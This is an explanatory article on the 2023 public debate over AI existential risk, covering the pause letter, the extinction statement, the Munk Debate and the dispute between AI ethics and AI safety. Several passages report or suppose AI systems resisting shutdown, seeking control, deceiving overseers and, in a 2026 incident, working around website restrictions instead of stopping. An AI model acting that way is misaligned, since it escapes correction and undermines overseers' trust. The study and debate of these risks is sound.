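# The 2023 public debate over whether AI threatens human existence

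## What was the 2023 argument about, and who took part?

In the spring of 2023, whether artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity, or leave people permanently without control of their own future, became a subject of public debate. Until then, mostly specialists had discussed it. Computer scientists, heads of AI companies and critics of those companies argued about it in open letters, interviews and newspaper columns. On 22 June, the Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates, held a debate on the question in a Toronto concert hall. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that the danger is real. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against them.

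An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. His definition, reproduced in the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, covers any outcome that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", so a worldwide tyranny that never ended would count even if humanity survived. Researchers who study discrimination by algorithms often use "existential" more broadly. For them, a risk can be existential for a particular person or community, as *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) points out.

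Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most intellectual tasks about as well as people, though researchers disagree on the definition. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what people intend. This is partly a technical problem, since nobody knows how to write down everything a person would want a machine to respect. Even perfect engineering wouldn't fully solve it, because different people want different things and sometimes ask for things that aren't in their interest.

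### The case for worry

The basic argument is much older than ChatGPT. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their builders took specific steps to prevent it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the argument the three-step form that most participants in 2023 had in mind.

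First, somebody gives an AI a goal. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. That skill doesn't make a system wise or kind. One of his examples is a machine whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

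Second, some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. If someone switches the sand-counter off, it counts nothing, so a plan that keeps it running will work better than one that doesn't. More computers and more energy would speed up the count. If engineers gave the machine a different goal, the sand would go uncounted, so protecting its present goal is useful too. Writers on the subject call such aims instrumental goals. A machine doesn't need to fear death to pursue them, which is why Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drives". He remarks that most adults have good reason to file a tax return, but one would not normally say they have a drive to do it.

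The third step is that people can usually stop a machine that misbehaves, but may fail with one that plans better than they do, because it could foresee the attempt and prepare for it. A common reply is that a program without a body can do little harm. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, answers that such a program could use people instead, through persuasion and deceit. He points to early signs of this in GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In one test before release, GPT-4 got a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots, by telling him that it had a vision impairment. Häggström calls such cases isolated and relatively harmless.

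The argument establishes less than its popular versions suggest. Bostrom's reasoning about self-preservation applies to agents whose goals extend some way into the future, and he lists circumstances in which an agent would have reason to change its own goals. The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build. Häggström, a mathematician sympathetic to AI safety, lists three other things that must be true: it is possible to build a machine vastly better than people at whatever taking over the world requires, this is achievable fairly soon, and without special care the machine's goals are liable to diverge from human welfare.

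The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon dispute the last of these premises, arguing that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out that killing people to make paperclips is wrong. Häggström replies that they conflate facts with values, and that a machine whose goal is to make paperclips need not share this human value. His reply successfully defends the claim that such a machine is possible, but it gives little help in estimating what goals a system will actually learn from its training, which was the subject of much of the later disagreement.

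### From GPT-4 to the extinction statement

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are both based on large language models, systems that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Within weeks of GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter dated 22 March 2023.

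The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and for a government moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, audited by outside experts and strict enough to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asked for government measures including dedicated regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content and liability for harm. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, clarified that the institute did not want to ban AI research in general or halt products already on the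 market.

The letter's opening questions concern propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as loss of control. Its notes cite a paper by critics of language models who soon objected to the letter.

More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by the time the press reported on it, and it now has 31,810 signatures. The Decoder listed Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell among the early signatories. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) pointed out that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, the companies doing most to sell the technology, were missing from the list.

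Geoffrey Hinton did not sign either. Hinton, then 75, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI. In March, CBS News asked him about the chances of AI wiping out humanity. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* quotes his reply: "It’s not inconceivable. That’s all I’ll say." At the start of May he announced that he had left Google. Some readers took this as a protest against the company, but he denied it on Twitter. He had left, he wrote in a post reprinted in Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023), so that he could talk about the dangers without weighing the effect on Google, which he thought had behaved very responsibly.

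Hinton had changed his mind about how machines compare with brains. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and he estimated that the technology behind ChatGPT has between half a trillion and a trillion. Yet in an interview quoted in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023), he said that GPT-4 knows "hundreds of times more" than any one person, which made him suspect that it has a better learning algorithm than the brain. He also stressed that many copies of one model can run at once and share what any of them learns almost immediately, whereas a physicist needs years to teach a student quantum mechanics. The copying argument is stronger because it follows from how digital machines work, while a large store of facts is weak evidence of an ability to plan or to outwit anyone.

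Hinton then turned to the argument from instrumental goals. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he told a conference that someone will sooner or later enable AI systems to set their own subgoals, and that "getting more control is a very good subgoal". His other fears included fake text and images, election manipulation and robot soldiers. He offered no solution. He said that stopping development might be rational, but that it was naive to expect this while Google competed with Microsoft and the United States with China.

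On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisation explains in the preamble that it kept the statement short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text might make it easier. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories on the day of release.

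Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories. This time the chief executives of the leading laboratories joined them: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates signed, as did professors at Chinese universities and scholars of climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons. Leaders from Meta had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). In the same release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called for confronting the threat to human existence while also grappling with malicious use and misinformation.

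If the laboratories had followed the March letter, they would have lost at least half a year of work. The May statement committed nobody to anything and named no measure, deadline or responsible body. This contrast probably explains much of why the two lists of signers differed. The statement is good evidence that many leading researchers took the possibility of extinction seriously, but readers cannot tell from a signature how likely the signer thought extinction was or what he or she would give up to prevent it.

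### Where the two research fields came from

Many of the sharpest replies to these documents came from people who had spent years working on the dangers of AI. They belonged to the field of AI ethics, which dealt mainly with bias, labour, surveillance, accountability and other harms of systems already in use. In 2023, "AI safety" meant work on the risks of losing control of very capable AI and of its catastrophic misuse.

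AI ethics grew out of studies of algorithmic bias and fairness, as Bristow and colleagues describe, and out of machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. Its researchers tend to trace problems to prejudices and inequalities in society that a system picks up and amplifies. Timnit Gebru, for example, made her name as co-author of a paper showing that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour, and later co-led Google's ethical AI team.

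In 2020 Gebru and several co-authors wrote a paper about language models, a version of which they published the next year. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) opens with the models' growth. In 2019 the well-known model BERT had 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. By 2021 the largest model had 1.57 trillion. They cite an estimate that one elaborate training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about five tonnes a year for an average person, and they observe that poor communities bear most of the damage from a warming climate while gaining least from English-language software. They also object that developers were collecting more text than anyone could document. Such collections over-represent the views of people who already dominate the internet, and a model trained on them repeats those views.

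"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from its description of a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. Errors are hard to notice because readers supply the meaning themselves. The paper cites the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them". It does not discuss extinction. It recommends assessing the environmental impact first, building only datasets small enough to document, and exploring research that does not depend on ever larger models.

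Google's managers objected to the draft. On 2 December 2020 Gebru announced that the company had forced her out. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, wrote instead that she had threatened to resign unless Google met certain conditions, and that the paper ignored too much relevant research. Gebru wrote that she had asked to negotiate a leaving date after her holiday, and that the company cut off her email before she got back. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reports both accounts. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, commented that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. By 15 December, over 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a protest, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). Many people in AI ethics saw the episode as an example of how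 a company treats research that touches its main business.

Bristow and colleagues trace AI safety to a different origin, problems in control theory, the engineering of systems that regulate themselves. Researchers had described these problems by the middle of the twentieth century, and Omohundro and Bostrom later gave them their current form. Many people who took up AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Some were also longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. On this view, if the future could contain a vast number of lives, preventing extinction matters more than nearly everything else.

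Funding for AI safety also had links to the effective altruism movement. Semafor reported that Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz put large sums into safety work with ties to the movement. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later traced the movement's origins further back, using the acronym TESCREAL for it and related ideologies. This history does not account for everyone who signed public warnings in 2023. Hinton became worried after decades of building neural networks. Häggström accepts the longtermist argument but now thinks it is an unnecessary distraction in public debate, because everyone alive today is at risk.

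### Kinds of sceptic

People who rejected the warnings did so on quite different grounds, and newspaper accounts often ran them together.

Some thought the danger too distant to worry about yet, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks holds a view close to this. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay that divides the debate into doomsayers, reformers and warriors, cites his opinion that people will see existential risks coming and have time to change course. He could be right even if a superintelligence would be very hard to control once it existed. There are two objections to his view. First, forecasts shortened quickly. In 2020 the most careful estimate put the middle of its range about three decades away, but by 2024, Häggström writes, estimates were often below ten years. Second, if a system had reason to hide its abilities until it was strong enough to resist,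 the warning signs might never appear.

People could have a low opinion of current AI systems and still worry about AI. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who was among the best-known critics of language models, signed the pause letter.

LeCun doubted that people would lose control of AI. He expected machines to surpass people eventually, but argued in Toronto that engineers could design them to be safe. He therefore accepted much of what Brooks doubted but rejected the premise about goals. Häggström counts him among the accelerationists, who fear that excessive caution and regulation will hold back the benefits of AI.

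Others were mainly concerned with who gained from talk of extinction. On the day the extinction statement was published, Emily Bender, a linguist and joint first author of the "Stochastic Parrots" paper with Gebru, wrote on Twitter that "AI bros" were shouting about a monster to distract from data theft, energy use and bias. Bristow and colleagues suggest that such talk could help companies by making their products look powerful, attracting investors and recruits, and encouraging costly rules that keep out smaller rivals. Companies could gain in these ways even if the danger were real. Bender also denies that language models understand anything, but that claim needs separate evidence, and someone could accept her charge against the companies while sharing Hinton's fears. Commercial interest also did not lead every company to the same position. Meta was building large language models too,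 but its chief AI scientist spent the spring dismissing the threat described in the statement that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed.

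## What was argued at the Munk Debate, and what did the vote show?

LeCun defended his dismissal of the threat at Toronto's Roy Thomson Hall, which was sold out, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. The resolution was "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." Bengio and Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argued for it, and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it.

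Each speaker had six minutes to open and a shorter turn to rebut the others. About 40 minutes of open discussion came before the closing statements, according to von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained votes won. Rudyard Griffiths, who chaired the debate, had interviewed all four speakers for The Hub, a Canadian news site.

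### The arguments and the replies

Tegmark told Griffiths that AI could wipe people out in three ways. A system could relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with human ones, much as people cut down a rainforest for money and drive species extinct as a by-product. A person who wants to kill as many others as possible could give that task to a superintelligent system that obeys its owner perfectly. Or AI could outcompete people. If it did every job better, companies that kept human workers or chief executives would lose to companies that didn't, as would armies with human generals and countries with human governments.

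Bengio relied on the argument from instrumental goals. He told Griffiths that a system may need to control its surroundings to survive long enough to finish its task, and that this can include pleasing or fooling the people in charge.

LeCun replied that a wish to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence. He argued that baboons and chimpanzees live in hierarchies, as people do, but orangutans have no desire to dominate, and the smartest people seldom want to lead. Engineers could therefore build machines "to be subservient to us". This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence automatically makes a machine ambitious, but it misses Bengio's point, because his machine would seek control only as a means to the task it already has.

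LeCun's design for safe AI addresses the point more directly. On stage he proposed "objective-driven" AI, in which objectives and safety constraints would control the system's behaviour, according to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording. The system would use a "world model" to predict the result of each possible action and plan accordingly. Its safety would depend on whether engineers can write constraints that cover what people care about. LeCun told Griffiths that the design was a potential solution "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works."

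He was confident anyway, because he saw safety as ordinary engineering. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe, since nobody had built one, but decades of hard work later made jets extremely reliable. He expected AI to develop the same way. Engineers would start with systems much less intelligent than people, keep them in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and make them smarter step by step. If AI couldn't be made safe, people wouldn't build it, just as they gave up on nuclear-powered cars.

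Tegmark thought that refining a technology step by step works only while its failures are small enough to survive. As evidence against the idea that developers would hold back, he told Griffiths that people had advised for years against connecting powerful systems to the internet, teaching them to code or teaching them to manipulate people, and that companies had done all three. *Munk Debate on AI* quotes Bengio's argument on stage that if LeCun was proposing solutions, he must believe "that there is a problem that needs to be fixed".

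Mitchell objected to a premise of many disaster stories, such as the one in which people ask a superintelligent machine to fix climate change and it exterminates them to end emissions. She called it a fallacy to suppose that a machine could surpass people in every respect and still lack the common sense to see what they meant. Her objection works against that story. Bengio himself told Griffiths that a badly specified goal could lead to actions "that maybe the AI doesn't realize is really bad for us", and it would be odd to call a machine superintelligent if it missed something so obvious.

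But a machine could understand a wish and have no motive to fulfil it, just as a con artist knows what his victim wants. This is Häggström's distinction between facts and values again, and like his reply about paperclips, it leaves open what goals training will produce. Training on human writing might instil human values as well as knowledge of them, and thought experiments can't settle whether it does.

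The two sides were closer on malicious use. Mitchell told Griffiths that "the bad actor scenario is the only plausible one", although she doubted that AI would add anything uniquely dangerous to existing technology. LeCun said that good people are more numerous and better funded, so they will have the more powerful AI. He cited social media companies, which use AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech. That example is a weak answer to Tegmark's worry that someone would ask an AI to design a biological weapon, because a moderator can remove a missed post an hour later, while one successful weapon could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

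Mitchell also argued more generally that society is resilient because its institutions and technologies form layers of complexity "that protect us in some way against any sudden shock". This makes a single terrorist attack unlikely to end humanity. It offers less protection in Tegmark's scenario of competition, where there is no sudden shock. Companies and ministries hand over one decision after another because their rivals have done so, and the institutions that should provide resilience give up control themselves. Mitchell thought people would remain too large a part of how AI works for this to happen in the near future.

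Tegmark argued that people would lose control and become economically useless, but he said only that this "could end badly". Tim Scarfe and David Foster, who discussed the debate on the podcast MLST, complained that he never gave a credible mechanism for extinction and that the panel's arguments were largely speculative.

The speakers also disagreed about how to act when nobody knows when superhuman AI will arrive. Bengio said he had no idea, but that preparation should start now "whether it’s three years or 30 years", because societies react slowly, as they have to climate change. Mitchell answered that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s had made similar predictions and been wrong. She compared restricting AI because of unfounded speculation to restricting vaccines for the same reason, and warned of lost benefits in medicine and science. Past failures are a good reason to distrust particular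 dates, but they give little reason for confidence that superhuman AI is decades away, since that is also a forecast.

According to von Wendt's summary, Tegmark put the risk above 10%, while LeCun thought it was as small as the risk of an asteroid wiping people out. Von Wendt first gave Bengio's estimate as 10% to 50%, but Bengio corrected him in the comments. That range referred to the arrival of superhuman AI, not extinction, and came from a show of hands among reinforcement-learning researchers at a workshop.

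### Why the two sides talked past each other

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who sided with Bengio and Tegmark, listed five ways the speakers failed to address each other's arguments.

- They treated work on safety differently. LeCun said that there was no existential risk because engineers would solve the problem, while his opponents wanted people to admit the risk so that somebody would solve it. Byrnes compared this to asking whether fire threatens a city that has a fire department.
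- All four drifted into arguing about how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether large language models could become it. The resolution mentioned no date and no type of AI.
- Both sides used arguments that mainly conveyed an attitude towards AI.
- They moved from whether the risk exists to which policies would be good. A person can believe in the risk and still oppose a ban on training large models, as Byrnes did at the time.
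- They slid into comparing causes, chiefly when Mitchell said that talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms.

The confusion about safety work, which Byrnes considered a minor problem, probably matters more than he thought because it changes what a "yes" vote means. Tegmark said that his side was "just arguing that the risk is not zero percent", and LeCun called the risk "negligible". Someone who put the risk at one in a thousand could have agreed with both of them.

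Byrnes also identified a disagreement that better definitions would not resolve. LeCun believed he knew roughly how to make a subservient human-level AI, while Byrnes thought the same design would produce an AI with callous disregard for people. LeCun's confidence that good AI would defeat bad AI also depends on whether his design would work, since the good side needs powerful systems it can trust.

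A later survey suggests that many experts divide along similar lines. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. Respondents fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that people could always switch off a misbehaving system. Others saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation. Mitchell, who told Griffiths that AI systems are "tools that we use", fits the first cluster well. LeCun doesn't fit neatly into either, since he expected machines to surpass people.

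Only 21% of respondents knew the idea of instrumental goals well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the term. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. His data support this only weakly, because the correlation of −0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Randomly assigned short readings on AI risk also produced no clear change of mind. Overall, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including most of the academics and industry staff. The response rate was about 10%, which may have favoured people with an interest in safety.

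Experts' estimates differ widely. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the 1,321 who answered one question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists three more recent, higher estimates from people who have worked at leading laboratories. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates cover such different periods and conditions that averaging them would not be useful.

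For a larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. If governments and companies added no new safeguards, the panel put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. The study used a lower threshold of harm, counting a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, so these figures are weak evidence about extinction.

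### What the vote can show

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the resolution and 33% opposed it, and 92% said that they might change their minds. Afterward, 64% supported it and 36% opposed it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing, which gave LeCun and Mitchell the win under the contest's rules even though nearly two-thirds of the voters still disagreed with them. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* gives their gain as 4%, probably because of rounding.

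Early reports put support for the resolution at 61% after the debate. According to von Wendt, the voting system broke down at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. He found no figure for how many replied. He also tried counting raised hands among the people sitting behind the stage and got nearly a tie, but they were a small part of the audience.

The switch to email matters because a change in who votes can look like a change of opinion. If nobody in the hall changed their mind, but opponents of the resolution were 14% more likely than supporters to answer the email (say 40% of opponents and 35% of supporters replied), support among those who replied would be 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.33 × 1.14), or about 64%, which matches the published result. Opponents would have needed to be about 30% more likely to reply to produce the early figure of 61%.

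Nobody knows whether this happened. LeCun and Mitchell may have persuaded some people, but a three-point swing is too small to show that without knowing who answered. Munk Debates (2023) made a separate mistake in announcing that "only 3 percent of the Munk Debate audience changed their opinions", because three points is the net change. In an audience of 1,000, the result would be the same if 30 people moved to the opposition and nobody moved away from it, or if 200 moved to it and 170 moved away.

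A survey at Harvard in March 2026 avoided this problem by comparing each person's answers before and after a talk. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and 89 people answered both times. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Twenty-nine people gave a higher answer after the talk, six gave a lower one and 54 did not change. Among those who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% gave a higher answer. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two gave a lower one.

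Matching each person's answers from before and after the talk shows that these 89 people gave different answers, which the Toronto vote could not show about anyone. They may not be typical, because the roughly 180 people who came had chosen an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 40 of those who answered beforehand did not answer afterwards. Nate Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the study, gave the talk. Greg Kestin, who shared the stage with him, raised counterarguments, but there was no opposing speaker, as LeCun and Mitchell were in Toronto.

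### The 2023 forecasts in December 2026

Tegmark told Griffiths that "there are many people who think we’ll have superhuman intelligence in two years", or even one, and concluded that the danger was imminent. No AI exceeded people at nearly all intellectual tasks by June 2025, and none does now. In some fields, however, AI has progressed faster than forecasters expected. AI systems became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, more than a decade ahead of the 2021 forecasts that Kestin and Soares cite.

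Mitchell was talking about the present when she said that "right now, we know that these systems have no agency of their own", and this was a fair description of GPT-4. She had looked into the CAPTCHA story that Häggström cites and found that GPT-4 could not use the web, and that a person had suggested the hiring site and typed in every step.

AI agents can now use the web and carry out long tasks with little supervision. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. These actions don't show that Claude has desires, and Mitchell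 denied that AI systems have them. But Bengio's argument requires only a system that pursues a task past the obstacles people put in its way, and such systems exist on a small scale.

Mitchell has continued to point out AI's mistakes. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a later public conversation at Princeton, she and Narayanan discussed her example of asking ChatGPT to draw a room without an elephant. It drew a room with an elephant in it and told her there was none. In 2025, Field still counted Bengio among the researchers who think that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation.

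LeCun made the boldest prediction of the four: "My bet is that within five years, those autoregressive LLMs will disappear". He expected developers to replace these large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, with more controllable systems that could reason and plan. The bet runs until June 2028, and he will probably lose it. Language models are still central to the industry, and LeCun himself says that investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into the hope that these models will reach human-level intelligence, a hope he called "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026).

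He acted on this opinion in late 2025, when he left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which aims to build AI with world models (Smith, 2025). In Seoul in October 2026, he conceded that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, but argued that understanding the physical world is much harder, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, yet no company has built a fully self-driving car.

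LeCun still has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). A week before Anthropic published its report, he blamed earlier incidents with rogue agents on leaky sandboxes (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). This explanation fits his view of safety as engineering, but in 2023 the sandbox was one of his reasons for expecting developers to keep each new system under control. He also told Griffiths that year that language models would be "intrinsically unsafe" if scaling could bring them to human-level intelligence. His current lack of concern therefore depends heavily on his belief that they will never reach that level.

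## Does talk of extinction distract from harms already happening?

Melanie Mitchell said in Toronto that talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms. Researchers in AI ethics had already been saying so for months. On 31 March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, replied to the pause letter. Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's former co-lead at Google, is a different person from Melanie Mitchell.

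Their first objection was to how the letter described the technology. They thought phrases such as "powerful digital minds" and "human-competitive intelligence" exaggerated what the systems could do and encouraged people to imagine a conscious being behind the text. People who imagine one will trust ChatGPT too readily. They may also blame the wrong party, because a story about a dangerous mind leaves out the company that built and released the system. The *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the DAIR Institute, the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google, traces the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". These harms include badly paid work, data taken without permission, synthetic media that repeats old prejudices, and power concentrated in a few companies.

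They supported the letter's calls for watermarks and for systems that record where a piece of media came from, which they had proposed themselves in 2021 (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

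The charge of exaggeration is less convincing for today's AI agents than it was for GPT-4. The point about accountability holds however capable the systems are, because a company is at least as responsible for a powerful system it releases as for a weak one.

### Three arguments under one name

People who called talk of extinction a distraction meant at least three different things, any of which could be true without the others: that attention is limited, that lawmakers would focus on the wrong problems, or that AI companies profit from the fear.

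*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the fullest version of the argument from limited attention. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, and academics can't study every danger at once. People also take cues from one another about what matters, so a whole society can end up focused on the same danger. The group, which includes a vice president at Google, accepts that some research on extinction is worthwhile but denies that the risk belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, made a similar complaint in October 2023, writing that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

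The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were more worried about badly aimed rules. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, they matched each fear in the pause letter with a problem that already existed:

- The letter warned of floods of propaganda. They pointed to careless reliance on AI, such as the 77 financial articles that the news site CNET drafted with an automated tool, 41 of which turned out to contain errors.
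- The letter asked whether to automate all jobs. They pointed to image generators built on artists' unpaid work, and to workers who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT for less than $2 an hour.
- The letter feared loss of control over civilisation. They pointed to chatbots that leaked confidential details, and to the chance that someone would hack an AI assistant and make it shut down other systems.

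A pause would do nothing about products already on sale. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought it unworkable to contain AI as governments contain nuclear weapons, because a language model about as good as GPT-3 already ran on a laptop. They preferred product safety and consumer protection law, with different rules for products such as search engines and medical tools. Their third example is relevant to both sides of the dispute, because an assistant that takes harmful actions on other people's systems is a present-day security problem and also a small case of what AI safety researchers fear.

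Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher and president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, made the charge against the companies most forcefully. In *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, Wong (2023) quotes her: "A fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story is being used to hijack attention". She expected the companies to "shape, hollow out, and effectively sabotage" any new AI agency they helped create. She told the Thomson Reuters Foundation, in an interview carried by Malay Mail (2023), that she instead favoured privacy law and labour organising, driven by the people most at risk.

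Sam Altman's behaviour that May gave her some support. He told a Senate panel that government intervention would be critical. Days later he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the European Union if the bloc's new rules were too strict, then said the company had no plans to leave. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) warned against people who want to profit from bringing fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters".

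This suspicion also appealed to people who wanted less regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen warned that rules meant to prevent extinction could create a cartel of approved companies (Meyer, 2023, *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*). But he concluded that everyone should build AI as fast as possible.

### Did the companies invent the fear?

Bender asked in an interview with CNN (2023) why executives who honestly believed they might cause human extinction didn't "just stop". One possible answer is the competition Hinton described. A company may think that if it stopped alone, a less careful rival would do the work instead. That reasoning is convenient for anyone with shares in the company, so outsiders have good reason for distrust.

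The biggest sellers of AI did not use the fear most, which suggests that it was not mainly a sales technique. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up", and years earlier Mark Zuckerberg had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Wong acknowledges that Altman, who did sign the extinction statement, was writing about the threat before he helped to found OpenAI.

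Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, add that industries under suspicion have usually played down the dangers of their products, as tobacco companies did. Wong also cites tobacco, but to argue that companies ask for regulation to look responsible. Both can be true, since a company may welcome regulation in general and fight a particular bill. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models. So some companies probably benefited from looking powerful and responsible, but the evidence that they created the fear for that purpose is weak.

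### Do the two concerns compete?

Swoboda and colleagues also question whether attention to one danger must reduce attention to another, since a person who starts to worry about AI may worry about more than one thing. They argue that ChatGPT's success explains the near-eightfold rise in generative AI investment, to $25.2 billion in 2023, more simply than talk of all-powerful machines, which critics might blame. ChatGPT's success also explains the rise in fear, they argue. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they allow that some distraction can happen. Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, and the paper's evidence on legislation ends in 2024.

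Some measures address both current harms and the risk of extinction. Independent audits can uncover biased systems as well as dangerous ones, and liability gives companies a reason to prevent both kinds of harm. Richards and colleagues themselves recommend research on detecting manipulative behaviour that AI systems develop without anyone intending it, a central problem in AI safety.

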